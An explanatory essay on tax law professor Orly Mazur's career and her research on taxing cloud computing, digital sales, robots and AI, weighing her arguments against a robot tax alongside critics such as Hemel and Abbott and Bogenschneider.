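# Orly Mazur's career and her research on taxing technology

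## Education, practice and academic posts

Orly Mazur is a Professor of Law at the Dedman School of Law of Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Dallas, Texas. She teaches tax law and writes about the problems that new technology creates for it: cloud computing, online sales, robots and, lately, artificial intelligence inside tax agencies. Judging by the media appearances she lists, journalists have asked her most often about robots and automation. They usually ask whether governments should adopt a robot tax, a tax on machines or software that replace human workers, which the business using them would normally pay.

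In her best-known article, *Taxing the Robots* (2019), Mazur argues against a robot tax and proposes that governments instead tax income from capital and income from labor more equally.

### From accounting to a law faculty

In an August 2020 interview with Marie Sapirie for Tax Notes, a publication for tax professionals, Mazur said she entered the University of Texas at Austin sure she would not major in accounting, until she took the accounting class. She liked solving problems in her tax courses, and she liked that the problems had concrete answers. According to her 2026 CV, she finished a bachelor's and a master's degree in accounting together in May 2004 and joined the Houston office of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) that September.

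She stayed less than a year. She worked in international tax planning, which means arranging the affairs of multinational companies to take into account the tax each country will charge. Many of her colleagues were lawyers, and she told Tax Notes that she admired how they found the gray areas in the law. She had gone into accounting for its concrete answers, but her interest in those gray areas led her to law school. She graduated first in her class from SMU in May 2008.

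In September 2008, the month Lehman Brothers collapsed, Mazur joined the business planning and taxation group at the law firm Haynes and Boone in Dallas. In February and May 2009, with the financial crisis still under way, she co-wrote two notes for the firm's website on the tax cost to a company of buying back or renegotiating its own debt. That cost is easy to miss because a company that pays $60 to retire $100 of debt can owe tax on the other $40, even though the buyback brings in no cash.

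Mazur began teaching at SMU as a part-time adjunct from August to December 2010, while still at the firm. She left practice in May 2011 and spent 2011–2012 at SMU as a visiting assistant professor. She then studied at New York University, where she completed an LL.M. in taxation, a specialist degree for people who already hold a law degree, in May 2013. SMU hired her as an assistant professor that year. She became an associate professor with tenure in 2019 and a full professor in 2025.

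### Why scholarship, and why technology

Mazur's academic career began when Christopher Hanna, who had taught her tax at SMU, called unexpectedly to suggest that she teach there as an adjunct. She had tutored throughout her own education but, as she told Tax Notes, did not know how people moved from tutoring into academia. She enjoyed solving clients' problems, but realized that she wanted to keep asking about the policy behind the rules.

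Hanna also showed her what a tax professor can do outside the classroom. He has advised the Senate Finance Committee on tax reform, worked with Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, and consulted for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the body of mostly rich countries that writes much of the guidance on international tax. Mazur said she admires that mix of teaching and policymaking, and Tax Notes suggested that her research puts her on a similar path. So far her work has been mostly scholarship. The closest things to policymaking on her CV are a Supreme Court brief in 2017 and short courses at the training institute of Taiwan's finance ministry.

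At NYU, Joshua Blank supervised her research paper and became her second mentor. She credits him with teaching her what makes a law review article persuasive and with helping her through the law faculty hiring process. In 2025 she reviewed *Untaxed*, which Blank wrote with Ari Glogower, for a tax journal.

Mazur's first topics came from practice. A 2011 article covered limits on the losses that owners of limited liability companies may deduct, and a 2012 article covered tax abuse and what the United States could learn from other countries' experience. Neither was about technology, which first appears in her work in 2013. That June she taught a course in Taiwan on taxing electronic commerce, and NYU gave its 2013 prize for the best tax paper to "Taxing the Cloud", her article on cloud computing.

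Mazur attributes her interest in taxing technology partly to conversations about topics like blockchain and robots with her husband, who works in technology consulting. She told Tax Notes that these conversations led her to a part of tax policy where a scholar could still add something new, because the technology keeps changing and each change has tax consequences. She was speaking to a friendly interviewer, and there is probably more to it. "Taxing the Cloud" predates her work on blockchain and robots by several years and is about cross-border income, which was her field at PwC.

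Mazur has also written about subjects other than technology. In 2017 she published two articles on social impact bonds, in which private investors pay for a social program and the government repays them if the program works. Her recent articles focus more on tax agencies. The latest is about artificial intelligence at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Mirit Eyal (2026) reviewed it in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, a column on new tax papers that Mazur helped to edit in 2017 and 2018.

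### Teaching and service

Mazur teaches federal income tax, corporate tax, tax accounting, the taxation of property sales, and a Tax and Technology Seminar. In its guide *Tax Law Courses*, SMU advises students to take the income tax class early because many other tax courses require it. Mazur told Tax Notes that it is her favorite because students arrive afraid of the subject and most end up loving it. Her *Orly Mazur CV 2023* lists the other four courses but not the seminar, so she seems to have added it about a decade after she began publishing journal articles on technology.

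In 2016 she won the Golden Mustang Award, a university-wide teaching prize. According to SMU's *Fall Teaching Awards*, it goes each year to a junior tenure-track professor, and the judges consider course design, scholarship and classroom performance. Alumni who graduated at least fifty years ago established the award.

Two outside posts matter most for her standing among other tax specialists. She chaired the tax section of the Association of American Law Schools in 2023–2024, after joining its executive committee in 2019. Since 2022 she has also been vice-chair of the International Tax Committee of the State Bar of Texas, which keeps her in touch with practitioners. The law firm Gray Reed (2013), announcing that two of its lawyers would lead the committee, said the committee shared knowledge among international tax specialists and ran a one-day seminar each year.

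### Some tax basics

Mazur writes her articles for readers who already know something about tax. Put simply, most of her arguments are about what a government taxes, who pays, and which place has the right to tax.

In *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), Asad Ramzanali, who directs technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, sorted the options by target (data centers, chips, data, AI companies and their products, automation), by payer, and by whether a local, state or federal government could adopt them. The list includes a robot gross receipts tax, which AI companies and their business customers would pay on total sales before deducting costs, and a robot tax, which employers would pay. The next entry, "labor-capital tax parity", is close to what Mazur wants instead of a robot tax.

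That phrase depends on the difference between two kinds of income. **Labor income** is pay for work, such as wages and salaries. **Capital income** is the return on owning something: profits, dividends, interest, or the gain when an owner sells an asset for more than it cost.

The United States treats the two differently in several ways. The easiest to see is the **payroll tax**, the tax on wages that funds Social Security and Medicare. The employer and worker each owe half, normally 7.65 percent of pay, with a yearly ceiling on the Social Security part. On a salary of $80,000, the employer withholds $6,120 and pays another $6,120 itself. Someone who receives $80,000 in dividends owes income tax on them but no payroll tax.

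The employer sends the government both halves of the payroll tax, but most economists think workers also bear much of the employer's half, because businesses offer lower wages than they otherwise would. Tax scholars use the term **tax incidence** for who ends up poorer because of a tax, as distinct from who sends the payment. With a robot tax, the employer would likewise send the payment, but the cost might fall on shareholders, customers or the remaining staff.

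The line between labor and capital is also less clear than it looks. The tax scholar Daniel Shaviro (2013) wrote that he does not regard capital income as a coherent category. He complained that in practice the label seems to cover the income of anyone who uses some capital, and that part of this income can be disguised pay for work. For example, a founder might draw almost no salary for ten years and then sell the company for $5 million. The law treats most of that money as a capital gain, though much of it is surely a reward for ten years of work. This complicates Mazur's position because it makes it harder to say exactly how lightly the law taxes capital. But it also supports her position, because the founder would gain nothing from the label if the law taxed both kinds of income alike.

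**Nexus** is the connection a business must have with a place before that place may tax it. In the United States, the term comes up mostly in disputes over state taxes. For decades, a state could make a seller collect its sales tax only if the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop, a warehouse or staff. A retailer without one could ship a $1,000 sofa into a state with a 5 percent sales tax and not collect the $50. The buyer was supposed to pay it to the state but rarely did. South Dakota challenged the rule in a case against the online furniture seller Wayfair, and in November 2017 Mazur joined a brief that tax law professors and economists filed in support of the state. The Supreme Court ruled for South Dakota in 2018 and dropped the physical presence requirement.

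The corresponding idea between countries is the **permanent establishment**, the fixed place of business that tax treaties traditionally require before a country may tax a foreign company's business profits. An office, branch or factory usually qualifies. If a company sells $10 million of online subscriptions a year to customers in a country where it has no premises or employees, that country cannot tax any of the profit under a traditional treaty. If the company opens an office there and runs part of the business from it, the country may tax the profit attributable to that office.

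Treaty writers chose this test when a company that did serious business abroad nearly always needed a building there. Mazur told Tax Notes that one challenge of a digital economy is adapting the idea of physical presence to digital transactions. When she appeared on Cross Border Tax Radio's *Taxation of Robots* in January 2026, one question for her was how a country should tax the profits a foreign business earns there through its robots' digital presence.

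## Cloud computing and digital sales

A company that needs computing power can buy servers and software, or it can pay to use a provider's over the internet. The provider may keep its servers in one country, employ its engineers in another and send its bills from a third. In "Taxing the Cloud", which won her the NYU prize and appeared in the *California Law Review* in 2015, Mazur asked how the United States should tax cross-border payments for these services.

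At the time, US law had no rules written for the cloud. Lawyers had to fit each payment into categories that Congress and the courts had developed for rented machines, licensed patents and hired labor. They then had to decide where the income arose and whether the provider had a taxable presence in the United States.

### One payment, three labels

Suppose a firm in Dallas pays a foreign company $100,000 a year for accounting software that the company runs on its own servers. The servers and staff are all abroad, and no tax treaty applies. The United States generally taxes a foreign company that does no business there only on certain income with a US source, including rents and royalties. The tax is 30 percent of the whole payment, and the customer has to withhold it. Whether the $100,000 is taxed therefore depends on what the payment is for.

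| If the payment is | the income arises where | and the US tax is |
|---|---|---|
| a fee for a service | the provider performs the service (abroad) | $0 |
| rent for the servers | the servers are (abroad) | $0 |
| a license fee for the software | the customer uses the license (Dallas) | $30,000 |

If the Dallas firm withholds nothing and the IRS later decides that the payment was a license fee, the firm can owe the $30,000 itself. The tax is also charged on the full payment, with no deduction for costs, so a provider that spent $80,000 to earn the $100,000 would owe $30,000 in tax on a $20,000 profit.

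The license label was always the hardest to defend for an ordinary subscription, because the customer gets no right to copy or resell the software. But the question was open well before Mazur's article. Kim et al. (2011), in *Character and Source of Income from Internet Business Activities*, asked whether income from cloud computing and web hosting was payment for services or for the use of intangible property. They noted that the answer also affects how much credit American companies selling abroad get for foreign taxes.

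Even when a cloud transaction is classified as a service, it can be hard to say where the provider performs it if software mostly carries it out. The main precedent involves a radio station in Mexico that broadcast mainly to listeners in the United States and earned almost all its income from advertisers there. In 1941 a federal tax tribunal held that the income was foreign because the station's equipment and employees were in Mexico, and an appeals court agreed the next year. International Tax Review's *International tax issues and cloud computing* treats the case as a guide to cloud income. On that reading, the location of the provider's equipment can determine the source of the income, regardless of where the customer is.

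If the provider put servers in Texas, it might be doing business in the United States and so have a taxable presence there. The United States would then tax its profit from that business at the ordinary corporate rate. According to International Tax Review, whether servers create a taxable presence depends on the facts of each case. The Bloomberg Law article *Impact of Cloud Computing on Permanent Establishments* (2015) argued that the cloud was making the permanent establishment test obsolete.

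Mazur objected that these rules could produce double taxation or no taxation at all. The provider's home country might tax the $100,000 as pay for a service performed there while the United States taxed it as a license fee. If the two countries swapped classifications, neither might tax it. She wanted Treasury to issue guidance first and the United States to seek an international agreement later. According to Tax Notes, she thought an international solution was most needed on the character of the income, its source and taxable presence.

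### Treasury's rules

Treasury proposed rules for classifying cloud payments in August 2019 and finalized them in January 2025, ten years after the article. The final rules, published in the Federal Register, define a cloud transaction as one that gives a person on-demand access over a network to computer hardware, digital content or similar resources. The 2019 draft would have used a list of factors to decide whether each transaction was a service or a lease. The final rules instead treat every cloud transaction as a service (KPMG, 2025).

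This removes the risk of the $30,000 tax for the Dallas firm. Products that run partly in the cloud and partly on the customer's own machine, such as some antivirus programs, get a single classification based on the main benefit the customer receives.

The old problem partly remains, because Treasury refused to treat temporary downloads like streaming. If the Dallas firm downloads the same accounting software to its own computers for a year, for the same $100,000, it is leasing a copy located in Dallas. The rent therefore has a US source, and the 30 percent tax applies again. Treasury reasoned that a download transfers something to the customer, who has to store it and can use it offline. Those differences are real, but it is hard to see why they justify $30,000 in tax.

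Treasury published a companion proposal on source, *Source of Income From Cloud Transactions* (IRS, 2025). As in the radio case, the customer's location would not matter. A provider would add up its yearly costs for developing or licensing the software, for the staff who run the service, and for servers and other equipment. The US share of that total would be the US share of the income. Pay for sales staff, lawyers and senior executives would not count.

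Suppose the provider opens an engineering office in Austin. It spends $50 million a year on software research, $20 million on operating staff and $30 million on servers. Austin accounts for 40 percent of its research payroll, and everything else is abroad. The IRS would use that payroll to locate the software costs, so $20 million of the $100 million in total costs would count as American. One-fifth of the Dallas firm's payment, or $20,000, would have a US source. Without the Austin office, the figure would be zero, however many American customers the provider had.

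Treasury has settled how to classify cloud transactions and proposed rules for the source of the income, but these rules do not define when a provider has a taxable presence. They give companies the certainty Mazur wanted but do less about her other worry, lost revenue, since a provider with no American staff or equipment still owes nothing on its American sales. Other countries do not have to follow them. Oosterhuis, Gershenfeld and Shirey (2025), in *Cloud Services Sourcing Regulations*, stressed that the United States needs to stay in line with international norms to avoid double taxation. BDO's *New IRS Rules for Digital Content and Cloud Transactions* (2026), published in *The Tax Adviser* in May, still described the source rules as proposed.

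### Profits inside a multinational group

The proposed formula counts the staff and assets of the company that earns the income, but not those of its affiliates. One commenter warned the IRS that this could understate US income when American companies do most of the development but a foreign affiliate signs the contracts with customers. The agency answered that it could still correct the result with other rules, including those on transfer pricing, the prices that companies in one group charge each other.

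Mazur had already argued that those rules work badly for the cloud. Suppose an American parent develops software and a subsidiary in a country with a 5 percent tax sells access to it, earning $100 million before it pays the parent. If the subsidiary pays $60 million for the software, the United States can tax that payment at 21 percent. If it pays only $20 million, another $40 million stays in the low-tax country and the group saves $6.4 million, leaving aside the separate US tax on some profits of foreign subsidiaries. The law requires the subsidiary to pay the price that unrelated companies would have agreed on, but a group that never sells its core software to outsiders has no such price for comparison.

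Mazur (2016), in *Transfer Pricing Challenges in the Cloud*, concluded that American multinationals had substantial freedom to move profits to low-tax countries, and that the OECD's plan against profit shifting did not go far enough. She recommended two alternatives. Under formulary apportionment, countries divide a group's worldwide profit using a formula that might include its sales, staff and assets in each country. Under a profit split, they divide the combined profit from a line of business according to what each affiliate contributed. Treasury's source formula resembles formulary apportionment, but it applies to one company at a time, so a group can still choose which company earns the income.

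Her alternatives need wide agreement among countries. If one country divides profit by sales and another by staff, both may tax the same dollars. The two-pillar solution, a 2021 agreement led by the OECD, is the obvious test of whether countries can agree. Pillar one would shift some taxing rights over the largest multinationals' profits to their customers' countries, even where the companies have no premises. Pillar two sets a minimum corporate tax rate of 15 percent.

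Mazur and Thimmesch (2024) cited the agreement's troubles in *Cooperative Federalism and the Digital Tax Impasse* as a sign that a major holdout can undermine years of work. Hungary, for example, held up the European Union's minimum-tax directive in 2022. The United States has been the biggest holdout since then. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force there. A year later the OECD announced a compromise that exempts groups with an American parent from much of pillar two, though not from the minimum taxes that countries charge on profits earned within their own borders. As of early 2026, many countries were applying pillar two's minimum tax, but pillar one, which comes closer to what Mazur wanted, had not taken effect.

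### Value-added taxes

More than 160 countries charge a value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption that businesses collect at each stage of production, with a credit for the VAT they have already paid. The United States has none, but American companies that sell abroad have to deal with it. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Taxation*, Mazur and Azam (2019) examined how VAT applies to cloud services.

Customs officers can collect tax on a parcel at the border, but not on a digital subscription. The seller may not know where the customer lives, and the customer may use the service in several countries. A small provider can also owe VAT in dozens of places where it has no physical presence.

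Mazur and Azam offered a range of fixes, from technology that verifies customers' identities to a VAT that runs in real time on a blockchain. One option uses banks and card companies to collect the tax. If a customer in France pays €12 for a service that costs €10 plus 20 percent VAT, the card company sends €10 to the seller and €2 to the French tax authority, so a seller in Texas never handles the tax. This would save small sellers a lot of work. But the card company would need to know what the customer bought and where the customer is, and a billing address can be out of date or false.

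### Digital products and the states

American states tax consumption mainly through sales taxes. *Wayfair*, the case in which Mazur had joined the professors' brief, let states make out-of-state sellers collect the tax, but it did not settle which products states tax. Mazur addressed that question with Adam Thimmesch, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, with whom she later wrote about language models.

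Most states wrote their sales taxes in the 1930s and 1940s to cover physical goods and any services the legislature chose to list. In Mazur and Thimmesch's account of how the lists grew, sellers of physical books, films and music had a reason to lobby for taxes on the digital versions, but hardly anyone lobbies to tax password managers or virtual private networks because these never had a physical rival. About half the states have joined an agreement with common definitions of some digital products, but it doesn't require them to tax those products, and no two states tax the same set. Thimmesch (2023) discussed a newer attempt at coordination in *The Scope of Digital Sales Tax Reform*, this one by the Multistate Tax Commission, an agency the states run together. The first problem on the commission's draft list was that the products keep changing.

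In 2020, as the pandemic drained state budgets, Mazur and Thimmesch argued that states should tax digital goods and services despite the practical and legal difficulties. Mazur had told Tax Notes that summer that a "digital services tax" was necessary. The term usually refers to a different kind of tax, one on the gross revenue that large technology companies earn from advertising and similar business. Lindholm and Frieden (2023), in *State Digital Services Taxes*, called that kind of tax a bad idea under any theory. Both work for the Council On State Taxation, which represents large companies. Their criticism covers state digital services taxes in general and may not apply to the consumption tax Mazur and Thimmesch went on to describe.

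In 2022, Karl Frieden and two co-authors raised an objection that does apply to it. They argued that states already tax many things that businesses buy, and that extending the sales tax to digital products makes this worse. Mazur and Thimmesch illustrate the problem with a business that buys a chair for $200, pays $10 in sales tax and passes on the full $210 to its customer. The customer then pays 5 percent on $210, which is $10.50, and 50 cents of that is tax on the original $10 of tax. Mazur and Thimmesch cite an estimate that about 40 percent of state sales tax comes from sales between businesses.

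Mazur and Thimmesch largely agree with Frieden on this point and favor a broad exemption that depends on whether the buyer is a business, instead of a list of exempt uses. Under current law, Target pays no sales tax on paper towels it will resell but may pay it on towels for its own bathrooms. But exempting only digital purchases would favor them over physical ones, and exempting every business purchase would lose so much revenue that states would have to raise their rates. So Mazur and Thimmesch say that states should not wait for a perfect exemption, especially when the people demanding one show less interest in a complete tax base. That is a fair reply to anyone using the problem to block all reform, but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint that a state adds to the tax on tax if it taxes cloud software before it exempts business buyers, or without ever exempting them.

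The 2024 article is mostly about how to get fifty states to coordinate their tax rules. When states and cities act alone, their rules differ. Chicago extended its amusement tax to some digital transactions, while Maryland adopted a digital services tax. Congress could impose one set of rules, but it has little expertise in state taxes and rarely updates its laws on them. Mazur and Thimmesch propose cooperative federalism, in which the states would write the rules and Congress would reward states that adopt them or threaten to override those that do not.

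Congress has used both methods successfully elsewhere. It made federal money for child support enforcement depend on states adopting a uniform law on cases that cross state lines, and every state adopted it. In 1999 it threatened to override state law in one area of financial regulation unless a majority of states passed a uniform law by a deadline, and a majority did so in time.

The proposal's weak point is the reward it offers states for cooperating. The bills that Mazur and Thimmesch cite as evidence of interest in Congress, none of which became law, would have let states collect tax from remote sellers if they simplified their rules. States badly wanted that power, and *Wayfair* gave it to them without that condition. Mazur and Thimmesch suggest other inducements, including grants and federal tax benefits, but don't choose among them or draft a bill. They also concede that companies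 that profit from the differences between states might try to defeat a cooperative scheme too.

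## Why she opposes a robot tax and what she proposes instead

Mazur first presented her work on robots in June 2017, a few months after the idea of a robot tax reached a wide audience. That February, the European Parliament had rejected a tax on robot owners to fund support for displaced workers. The next day Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft, said that governments should tax companies' use of robots. Bruegel's *Taxing robots?* (2017) summarized his reasoning that the government taxes a worker's income, so it should impose a similar level of tax on a robot that takes over the work.

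Mazur called a robot tax the wrong tool in "Taxing the Robots", published in the *Pepperdine Law Review* in 2019. She reached the same conclusion in a 2024 book chapter, *The Taxation of Robots and Its Global Challenges*, where she called the tax "not the best solution". The article is mainly about how the United States taxes capital and labor, while the chapter covers robot taxes from an international perspective. She also wrote "Policy Options to Address the 'Robot Threat'", which SMU's page about her lists as forthcoming in 2026.

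### The case for a robot tax

In *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018) made the case for taxing robots that Mazur answers. They accept that automation raises productivity and creates some new work, but they expect it to widen inequality and cause serious disruption, even if most displaced workers eventually find other jobs.

Automation could also reduce tax revenue, because most US tax revenue comes from workers and robots pay no income or payroll tax. Abbott and Bogenschneider put the loss at roughly $700 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. They took a consulting firm's estimate that existing technology could eliminate $2.7 trillion a year in American wages and multiplied it by the 25 to 55 percent of income that workers pay in tax. They call this method very rough, and it probably overstates the loss because it assumes that displaced workers never earn again and that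 nobody pays tax on the money their employers save.

Abbott and Bogenschneider also argue that the tax system itself encourages companies to automate. An employer owes payroll tax on a cashier's wages but not on a self-service kiosk, and it can often deduct the price of a machine faster than the machine wears out. Suppose a company that pays tax at 21 percent buys a $100,000 robot that lasts five years. Deducting the whole price at once saves it $21,000 in tax in the first year, while spreading the deduction evenly saves it $4,200 a year for five years. The total is the same, but at 5 percent interest the immediate deduction is worth about $1,900 more.

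Mazur agrees with much of this diagnosis but disagrees about the remedy. Abbott and Bogenschneider proposed five remedies: deny companies a deduction for automated workers, charge an automation tax modeled on unemployment insurance, give tax breaks for human workers, make corporations pay a version of the self-employment tax, and raise the corporate tax rate. Only the first two single out robots, so the two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest.

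### Her objections

Mazur went through her objections in a November 2022 podcast for Tax Notes. To tax robots, a legislature would have to define them, and she asked whether the word "robot" covers only physical machines or also software and online bots. If it covers only machines, a warehouse pays tax on its robotic arm while an insurer that replaces its claims staff with software pays nothing. Including software would make it hard to justify exempting a spreadsheet. Countries might also choose different definitions, so that two of them could tax the same income, or neither could, as with cloud payments. Tax law already has many awkward definitions, so the difficulty of defining a robot counts against the tax but doesn't rule it out.

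The next problem is what to tax. A robot earns no income of its own, so the government has to invent a figure. One proposal assigns the robot a fictional salary. Another treats a high ratio of company sales to employees as a sign of automation. That ratio is easy to calculate but measures automation poorly. A diamond wholesaler with four employees and $20 million in sales would look far more automated than a car factory full of robots.

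Mazur also asked how a tax authority would distinguish machines that replace workers from those that help them or do work nobody did before. This seems to me her hardest practical objection to answer, because a company that buys new software and hires fewer people the next year may not itself know whether one caused the other.

Hemel, in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* (2020), disputes other parts of Mazur's argument but refers readers to her critique on this point. In his example, Moe's Tavern replaces one bartender with a machine, while a new bar opens with only machines. A tax on layoffs caused by automation would apply to Moe's, even though it still employs people, but not to the new bar, which never hired anyone.

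Her economic objection is that a robot tax would make robots more expensive, so companies would invest less in them and society would lose some of the productivity. She said it is "never a good idea to penalize technological progress", which is too strong. If the tax system already subsidizes robots, as she believes, a tax that cancels the subsidy would only offset that advantage. The higher taxes on capital income that she proposes would also make robots less profitable to own, but they would not push companies away from robots and toward other machines.

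Mazur also warned that companies would move abroad if one country taxed robots and another did not. This risk is greater for a factory that exports its products than for a bar in Dallas, which can't move. Software moves most easily, so she also expects companies to avoid the tax by running programs on foreign servers if the tax is owed where the robot is located. She added that such a complicated tax would confuse honest companies and leave tax authorities unable to check what companies report.

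### What she would do instead

To bring the taxes on capital and labor closer together, Mazur concentrated in the podcast on the payroll tax and gave three options.

The most extreme option Mazur discusses is to repeal the payroll tax and replace it with a tax that depends less on labor. She conceded that this is politically infeasible and would cost the government a lot of money. Abbott and Bogenschneider put wage taxes at more than a third of federal revenue. Taxes on investors could not easily fill the gap. By Hemel's figures, individual taxpayers reported about $980 billion in taxable interest, dividends and capital gains in 2016. The payroll tax raised about $1.1 trillion that year, so the government could have taken all of that investment income and still fallen short. It would also have had to tax corporate profits more heavily, or tax investment income that the law now exempts.

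A second option is to exempt employers from their half of the tax, which would give up roughly half the revenue. The third is to give workers relief, either through a wage credit or by exempting the first part of their wages. If Congress exempted the first $10,000 of wages from the worker's half, each worker who earned at least that much would save $765 a year. For 160 million workers, the total would be about $120 billion a year. Mazur gave no figures of her own, but she acknowledged that all three options would lose revenue that Social Security and Medicare need. She also said that the government will need a new source of revenue even if it doesn't change the payroll tax.

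In the 2019 article, that source is partly higher taxes on capital income, but it matters which ones. A company that earns $100 and pays the 21 percent corporate tax has $79 left to distribute. A shareholder in the top bracket owes 23.8 percent of that, or about $19, so the government collects about $40. Hemel puts the top federal rate on wages at about 40 percent too. Corporate profits and top wages are therefore already taxed at roughly the same rate when both the company and a rich shareholder pay in full.

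The gap arises when one of them does not pay in full. The company may deduct its equipment immediately, a retirement account may own the shares, or the owner may hold the shares until death, and the heirs can then sell them without paying tax on the earlier gain. Hemel cites an estimate that taxable accounts held less than a quarter of corporate stock in 2015. Parity therefore depends more on changing these rules than on raising the rate on dividends.

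Mazur would also spend more on workers. Her proposals include education grants, cheaper student loans, tax breaks for employers that train people, longer or larger unemployment benefits, and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. She mentions a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, but notes that it is controversial and extremely expensive. Abbott and Bogenschneider cite an estimate that the United Kingdom's entire welfare budget, shared equally among its residents, would pay each only £324 a month.

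Mazur's suggestion of comprehensive minimum wage policies conflicts with her other proposals. A higher minimum wage makes workers more expensive relative to machines, which is the same effect she criticizes in the payroll tax.

### Does the tax code favor robots?

Hemel, then at the University of Chicago, argues that it makes no sense to say the law favors capital without specifying a baseline for comparison. In his example, scaled up here, two people each earn $10,000 and face a 40 percent tax rate. One spends everything immediately and gets $6,000 of goods under any of the systems below. The other saves for a year at a 10 percent return.

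| Tax system | What the saver can spend after a year |
|---|---|
| 40% on all income, including the return | $6,360 |
| 40% on wages, 20% on the return | $6,480 |
| 40% on spending only | $6,600 |

The US system is closest to the middle row. It leaves the saver $120 better off than a full income tax would and $120 worse off than a consumption tax would. Mazur assumes that a full income tax is the right standard when she writes that the law undertaxes capital income. She may be right, but many tax scholars prefer a consumption tax, and her claim needs an argument against their view.

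Despite his criticism, Hemel would oppose cuts to capital gains taxes as long as a consumption tax is not an option, partly because founders can disguise pay for their work as capital gains. So his criticism weakens Mazur's reason for taxing capital more heavily, but it does less to weaken the proposal itself.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo instead used an economic model to work out the best taxes on capital and labor, then compared them with the actual ones. According to MIT Sloan, they found that the average tax rate in the 2000s and 2010s was 25 percent on labor and 5 percent on capital such as equipment and software, and concluded that the difference encourages companies to automate. Brookings' *Does the U.S. tax code favor automation* reports that they focused on reducing the immediate deduction for equipment. Their findings support Mazur without relying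 on her baseline, though they depend on the model's assumptions about how people and investors respond to taxes.

Hemel's point about the payroll tax is a stronger objection. Without an employer payroll tax, a job might pay $50,000. The employer's half of the tax on that wage is $3,825, so the worker seems to cost $53,825, while the employer owes no payroll tax on a robot that does the same job. But if workers bear the whole tax, which Hemel calls the standard view, the employer cuts the wage to about $46,447, pays about $3,553 in tax on it, and still spends $50,000 in total. The tax then makes the worker poorer but gives the employer no reason to buy a robot.

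Mazur's claim does hold where wages cannot fall. If the legal minimum is $15 an hour, or about $30,000 a year, the employer has to pay the $2,295 of payroll tax on top of that wage. Many of the jobs that kiosks could replace pay close to the minimum. For higher-paid workers, her payroll tax options would mostly raise take-home pay. That may be a good reason to adopt them, but it would do little to slow automation.

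Hemel also calculated whether faster deductions favor robots, in answer to Abbott and Bogenschneider, who had compared a $100,000 robot with a worwho earns $100,000 over seven years. Hemel replied that at 10 percent interest those wages are worth $69,549 today, so the fair comparison is with a robot at that price. A company that hires the worker can put $69,549 into some other investment, deduct it immediately, and draw on it to pay the wages. Each withdrawal adds to the company's taxable income, but the deduction for wages cancels the addition. The company therefore gets the same first-year deduction whether it buys the robot or hires the worker.

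That works if the whole system taxes cash flow, which the US system does not. A company can borrow to buy the robot and also deduct the interest. Hemel replies that this doesn't matter if the lender pays tax on the interest, but he also notes that foreign and tax-exempt investors, who often pay none, hold much of US corporate debt. When the lender pays no tax, the government subsidizes the purchase, and Mazur's broader claim that tax incentives lead to too much investment in automation still holds.

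In July 2025, after Hemel wrote, Congress permanently restored the full immediate deduction for equipment acquired after January 19 of that year. The deduction had been shrinking by 20 percentage points a year since 2023. It was temporary when Mazur criticized it and is now a permanent tax break by her standard, though it is neutral by the consumption tax standard.

Hemel also doubts the predictions of lost revenue. Much of a robot's price pays the engineers who designed it, and engineers usually face higher tax rates than bartenders. If automation moves $1 million of pay from bartenders to engineers, total revenue probably rises. His argument is weaker when the money goes to shareholders. Eyal (2026), in *SSRN Review Roundup Eyal Reviews Harpaz's Taxing AI*, pointed to the chipmaker Nvidia's $5 trillion market value as a sign that the gains from AI are going to a narrow group of firms and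 investors. If that continues, Mazur's worry about lost revenue will be better founded for AI than for robot bartenders.

### A small robot tax and a tax on AI

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), the economists Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning gave a reason to tax robots that does not depend on any bias in the tax code. A government can reduce inequality through the income tax, but high rates discourage work. In their model, robots hold down pay more for low earners than for high earners, so a tax that slows the spread of robots narrows the pay gap before income tax. A small tax does little economic harm because companies give up only the robots that were barely worth buying. Costinot and Werning estimated the best rate at 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, or $1,000 to $3,700 on a $100,000 machine. They also found that the best rate can fall as automation spreads.

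This contradicts Mazur's view that taxing technology is never a good idea, but such a low rate would not replace much lost payroll tax. Her practical objections would also still apply. When Slashdot's *A Modest Robot Levy Could Help Combat Effects of Automation* covered research of this kind, one commenter asked whether a conveyor belt that replaces a forklift driver counts as a robot.

South Korea avoided part of that problem because it could use the definition of automation equipment it already had. Its companies could subtract 3 to 7 percent of their spending on such equipment from their corporate tax, and in 2017 the government announced that it would cut those rates by up to two percentage points. A company buying $1 million of equipment would pay at most $20,000 more in tax, which is within or below Costinot and Werning's range. Commentators call the change the world's first robot tax,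 though it only reduced a tax break.

The case for anything larger depends on how many jobs disappear. In 2022 Mazur cited forecasts that automation could take over up to 30 percent of hours worked worldwide by 2030 and that robots would displace 47 percent of US jobs. She called such claims very controversial and cited studies that found no overall job loss. She also overstated the second forecast, since the study behind it described 47 percent of jobs as at high risk and did not predict that all of them would disappear.

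Mass unemployment had not arrived by August 2026, when Gates renewed his proposal. Manufacturing Dive reported that he wanted to meet world leaders before unemployment rises sharply, and that manufacturers were short of workers. This evidence supports Mazur's caution about the old forecasts but is little help in predicting the next ten years. Gates expects AI to take on work in law, medicine, customer service, software and manufacturing within a decade, and to create far fewer new jobs than exist today unless governments act.

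Gates now wants to tax AI tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, as well as robots. Like Mazur, he argues that the payroll tax and the deduction for equipment encourage companies to use machines, and he would spend the money on retraining and a stronger safety net, as she would. He admits that critics called his original idea economically inefficient. In *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, Hebous and Klemm (2026) make the same criticism of AI taxes in general and, like Mazur, prefer broader reforms.

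A token tax would avoid some of the problems Mazur raised. AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, so the government would not need to define a robot or invent a salary for it. But a hospital that uses a model to help its doctors would pay the same tax per token as a call center that uses one to replace its staff. A company could also run a model on its own computers, where no outside seller counts the tokens.

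## AI and blockchain in tax agencies

Mazur has also asked how tax agencies should use new technology. She covered blockchain in a 2022 article, and in 2024 she and Thimmesch wrote about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents. Her 2025 article, the most cautious of the group, is about AI at the IRS.

### A shared ledger

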